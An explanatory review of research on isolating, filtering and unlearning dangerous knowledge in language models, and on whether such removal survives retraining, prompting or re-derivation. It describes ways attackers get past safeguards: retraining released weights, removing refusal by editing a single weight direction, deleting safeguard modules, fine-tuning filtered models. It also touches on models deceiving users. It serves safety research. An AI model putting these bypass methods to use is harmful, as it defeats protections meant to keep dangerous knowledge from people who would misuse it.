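The auditor also needs to retrain the model, because its test score is a poor guide to how quickly an ability would return. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess, molecular formulas, web pages and other data without letting them learn from examples of a chosen skill. They later restored those examples and measured how much training each model needed to acquire the skill. Among 207 runs in which the model initially scored close to the minimum, the score correctly predicted which of two runs would need more data only 53% of the time. Predictions based on how good an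 ordinary model of the same size was at the skill after the same general progress were right 85% of the time.

Fast relearning doesn't prove that the model has a hidden copy, either. Marosi and Antal compared the real rules for answering a check in chess with a scrambled version that was equally hard to learn from scratch. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rules as the real ones. These models had no hidden copy to recover, so the rest of their training must have helped them learn the real rules faster.

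An auditor can allow for this by retraining both the audited model and one that never learned the ability. In the chess experiments, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had lost it through unlearning or a change in training data. When further training left out replies to check, models unlearned by gradient ascent still regained most of the skill within 12 steps, while those that had never learned it hardly changed. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues trained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards they had added after the original training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge.

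### When someone retrains the model

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, so isolation can only increase the amount of retraining needed for recovery. The best evidence of how much comes from data filtering, which GRAM and selective masking have roughly matched in smaller relearning tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. These models resisted recovery through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

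Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of what those models originally trained on. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust, then continued training it on the unfiltered data. Before this further training, 18% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for an ordinary model at that stage.

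Training a model of that size for 13% of its original run would be expensive for an individual but affordable for a large organisation. Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They also say it is poorly understood how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

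These costs apply only if the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights, since anyone could switch a disabled module back on. A developer who wants to give only some users access to the model's knowledge of a subject therefore has to keep the full model on its own servers.

### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A user can also give a filtered model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

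Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect removal can't prevent this. In their example, a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can describe a tiger in those terms and ask about it. Removing those concepts too would stop the model from understanding zebras.

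Shumailov and colleagues argue about what removal can achieve in principle and don't measure how often it works. O'Brien and colleagues' test shows that models can use supplied information, but only to find an answer in a short passage. It doesn't show how much a filtered model would help someone who needed to combine hundreds of papers, correct mistakes in them and plan experiments. They also point out that someone who can find the relevant text could read it themselves, so the model adds a serious risk only if it can do something with the text that the person can't.

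A separate safeguard called *circuit breaking* can help here. It fine-tunes small adapters so that harmful text produces activations perpendicular to the ones it originally produced, which disrupts the model's processing of that text. When O'Brien and colleagues added this to their filtered models, the models were less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. But none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt.

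Once the developer has deleted the virology module, they also can't monitor its activations to detect when a user supplies information about virology. They would have to check the prompts and answers directly, which is why Shumailov and colleagues call for content filtering. The model's ability to use supplied text can also be helpful when it runs on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

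### When the model can work out what is missing

The third possibility is that a model learns or derives the missing knowledge from everything else it knows. Marosi and Antal have the clearest evidence for this. They trained chess models only on games without checks, then showed them positions in which a player was in check. The models' highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's actual move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all games.

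The models still lacked part of the skill. In another experiment, a model read ordinary chess games but never learned from the replies to check. When in check, it gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. Training on the missing replies quickly corrected much of this without changing how the model ranked the legal moves. It had apparently already learned which replies were good, and mainly needed to learn that it had to deal with the check.

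Marosi and Antal describe how much a partial filter leaves with a simple equation. Let f be the share of examples that the model still learns from. At the same level of general progress, its odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king exposed are

odds(f) = f·odds(1) + (1 − f)·odds(0),

where odds(1) belong to a model trained on every example and odds(0) to one trained on none. Suppose the fully trained model is right 99% of the time (odds of 99) and the other is right half the time (odds of 1). With a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.8, so the model is right about 92% of the time. The equation also worked well for country capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters, but most other skills needed an extra fitted adjustment.

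As the chess models improved overall, those that had never trained on replies to check fell further behind. Their odds of a legal reply went from about 13% of a fully trained model's to about 1.4%. Yet they needed less data to catch up. The same happened with country capitals in two runs of the larger model. From the last three checkpoints where the researchers restored the examples, the first run needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the data a new model would need, and the second needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. At three earlier checkpoints, neither run had reached the target.

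This makes the scaling results for GRAM and for Rathi and Radford's token filter less reassuring. Both methods removed more ability, relative to an ordinary model, as models grew. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that a larger model could be further behind an ordinary model in ability but still easier to retrain than a smaller one, although they haven't tested models with deleted modules.

Models may not be able to derive dangerous biology as easily as a chess rule. The rule for escaping check follows closely from what a player learns elsewhere, such as not moving the king to an attacked square. When Marosi and Antal also withheld examples of related positions, their estimate of what the model learned from the rest of its training fell by 63%. Training on replies to knight checks, which a player can't block, also didn't teach a model to block other checks. Some laboratory knowledge is more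 like an arbitrary fact, which a model couldn't work out by reasoning without an experiment or a source.

Deleting the most relevant subspace may not stop a model from learning a withheld skill. Marosi and Antal removed the directions through which their chess models used attacked squares to choose king moves. The models then needed only 2.9% more data to learn the skill. Someone trying to prevent this would have to remove far more than the obvious feature, which would increasingly damage legitimate abilities.

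A model can also appear to re-derive filtered knowledge when the filter missed some of the material. Rathi and Radford recall that users could get basic French from GPT-2 because its English training pages contained occasional fragments of French that its developers had missed. Better labels or absorption into a module could reduce this problem, but neither would stop a model from inferring what the permitted material implies.

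A commenter on the forum post about GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that isolation would still be worthwhile if models could learn continually or re-derive what they lack. The commenter's reasons are that a developer can monitor the material that a user feeds into a closed model, and that a model needs more resources to read millions of tokens of virology than to use knowledge it already has. The first argument doesn't apply to a model running on the user's own computer. The second depends on a resource requirement that Marosi and Antal found falls as models improve.

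### Dangerous features and protective ones

A module's weights are much easier to delete than to restore. In Roland and colleagues' models with 800 million parameters, each module has about 49 million weights. Anyone with the model can set them all to zero, but restoring the knowledge requires finding suitable values, which takes data and computing power. This difference helps the developer when the module holds dangerous knowledge, but it helps an attacker when the module holds a safeguard, because the attacker can delete it without any data.

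Refusal already has a similar weakness, since researchers have removed it from ordinary models by editing the weights along a single direction. Roland and colleagues describe refusals as a layer on top of knowledge the model still has, so removing the layer exposes the knowledge. Isolating refusal more completely during training would make it easier for the developer to study and strengthen, but also easier for others to remove cleanly.

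It therefore makes sense for a developer releasing a model to isolate dangerous knowledge and delete it, but to spread safeguards as widely as possible. Ablating dangerous knowledge fails if the model holds a second copy, whereas a second copy of a safeguard is useful because an attacker has to find both. If five independent mechanisms can each trigger a refusal, the model can still refuse after an attacker disables four of them.

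It seems possible to train a model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject without teaching it the subject. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could still learn to refuse medical questions, and that refusal training generalised better in them than in an ordinary model. In earlier work on toxic language, however, models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond safely.

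O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering may work for knowledge because precise facts come from a small part of the training data, and an attacker has to supply them again once they are filtered out. It may not work for tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show them without any special information. They tested variants of a model that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models.

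If they are right, isolating deception will give less protection than isolating virology, even if the isolation works equally well. A capable model needs few new facts to mislead someone, so a little further training could restore the tendency after a developer deletes it. The understanding that lets a model deceive a user probably also helps it recognise a scam or notice that another AI system is lying. If both abilities use the same subspace, deleting it would also make the model worse at protecting people from deception.
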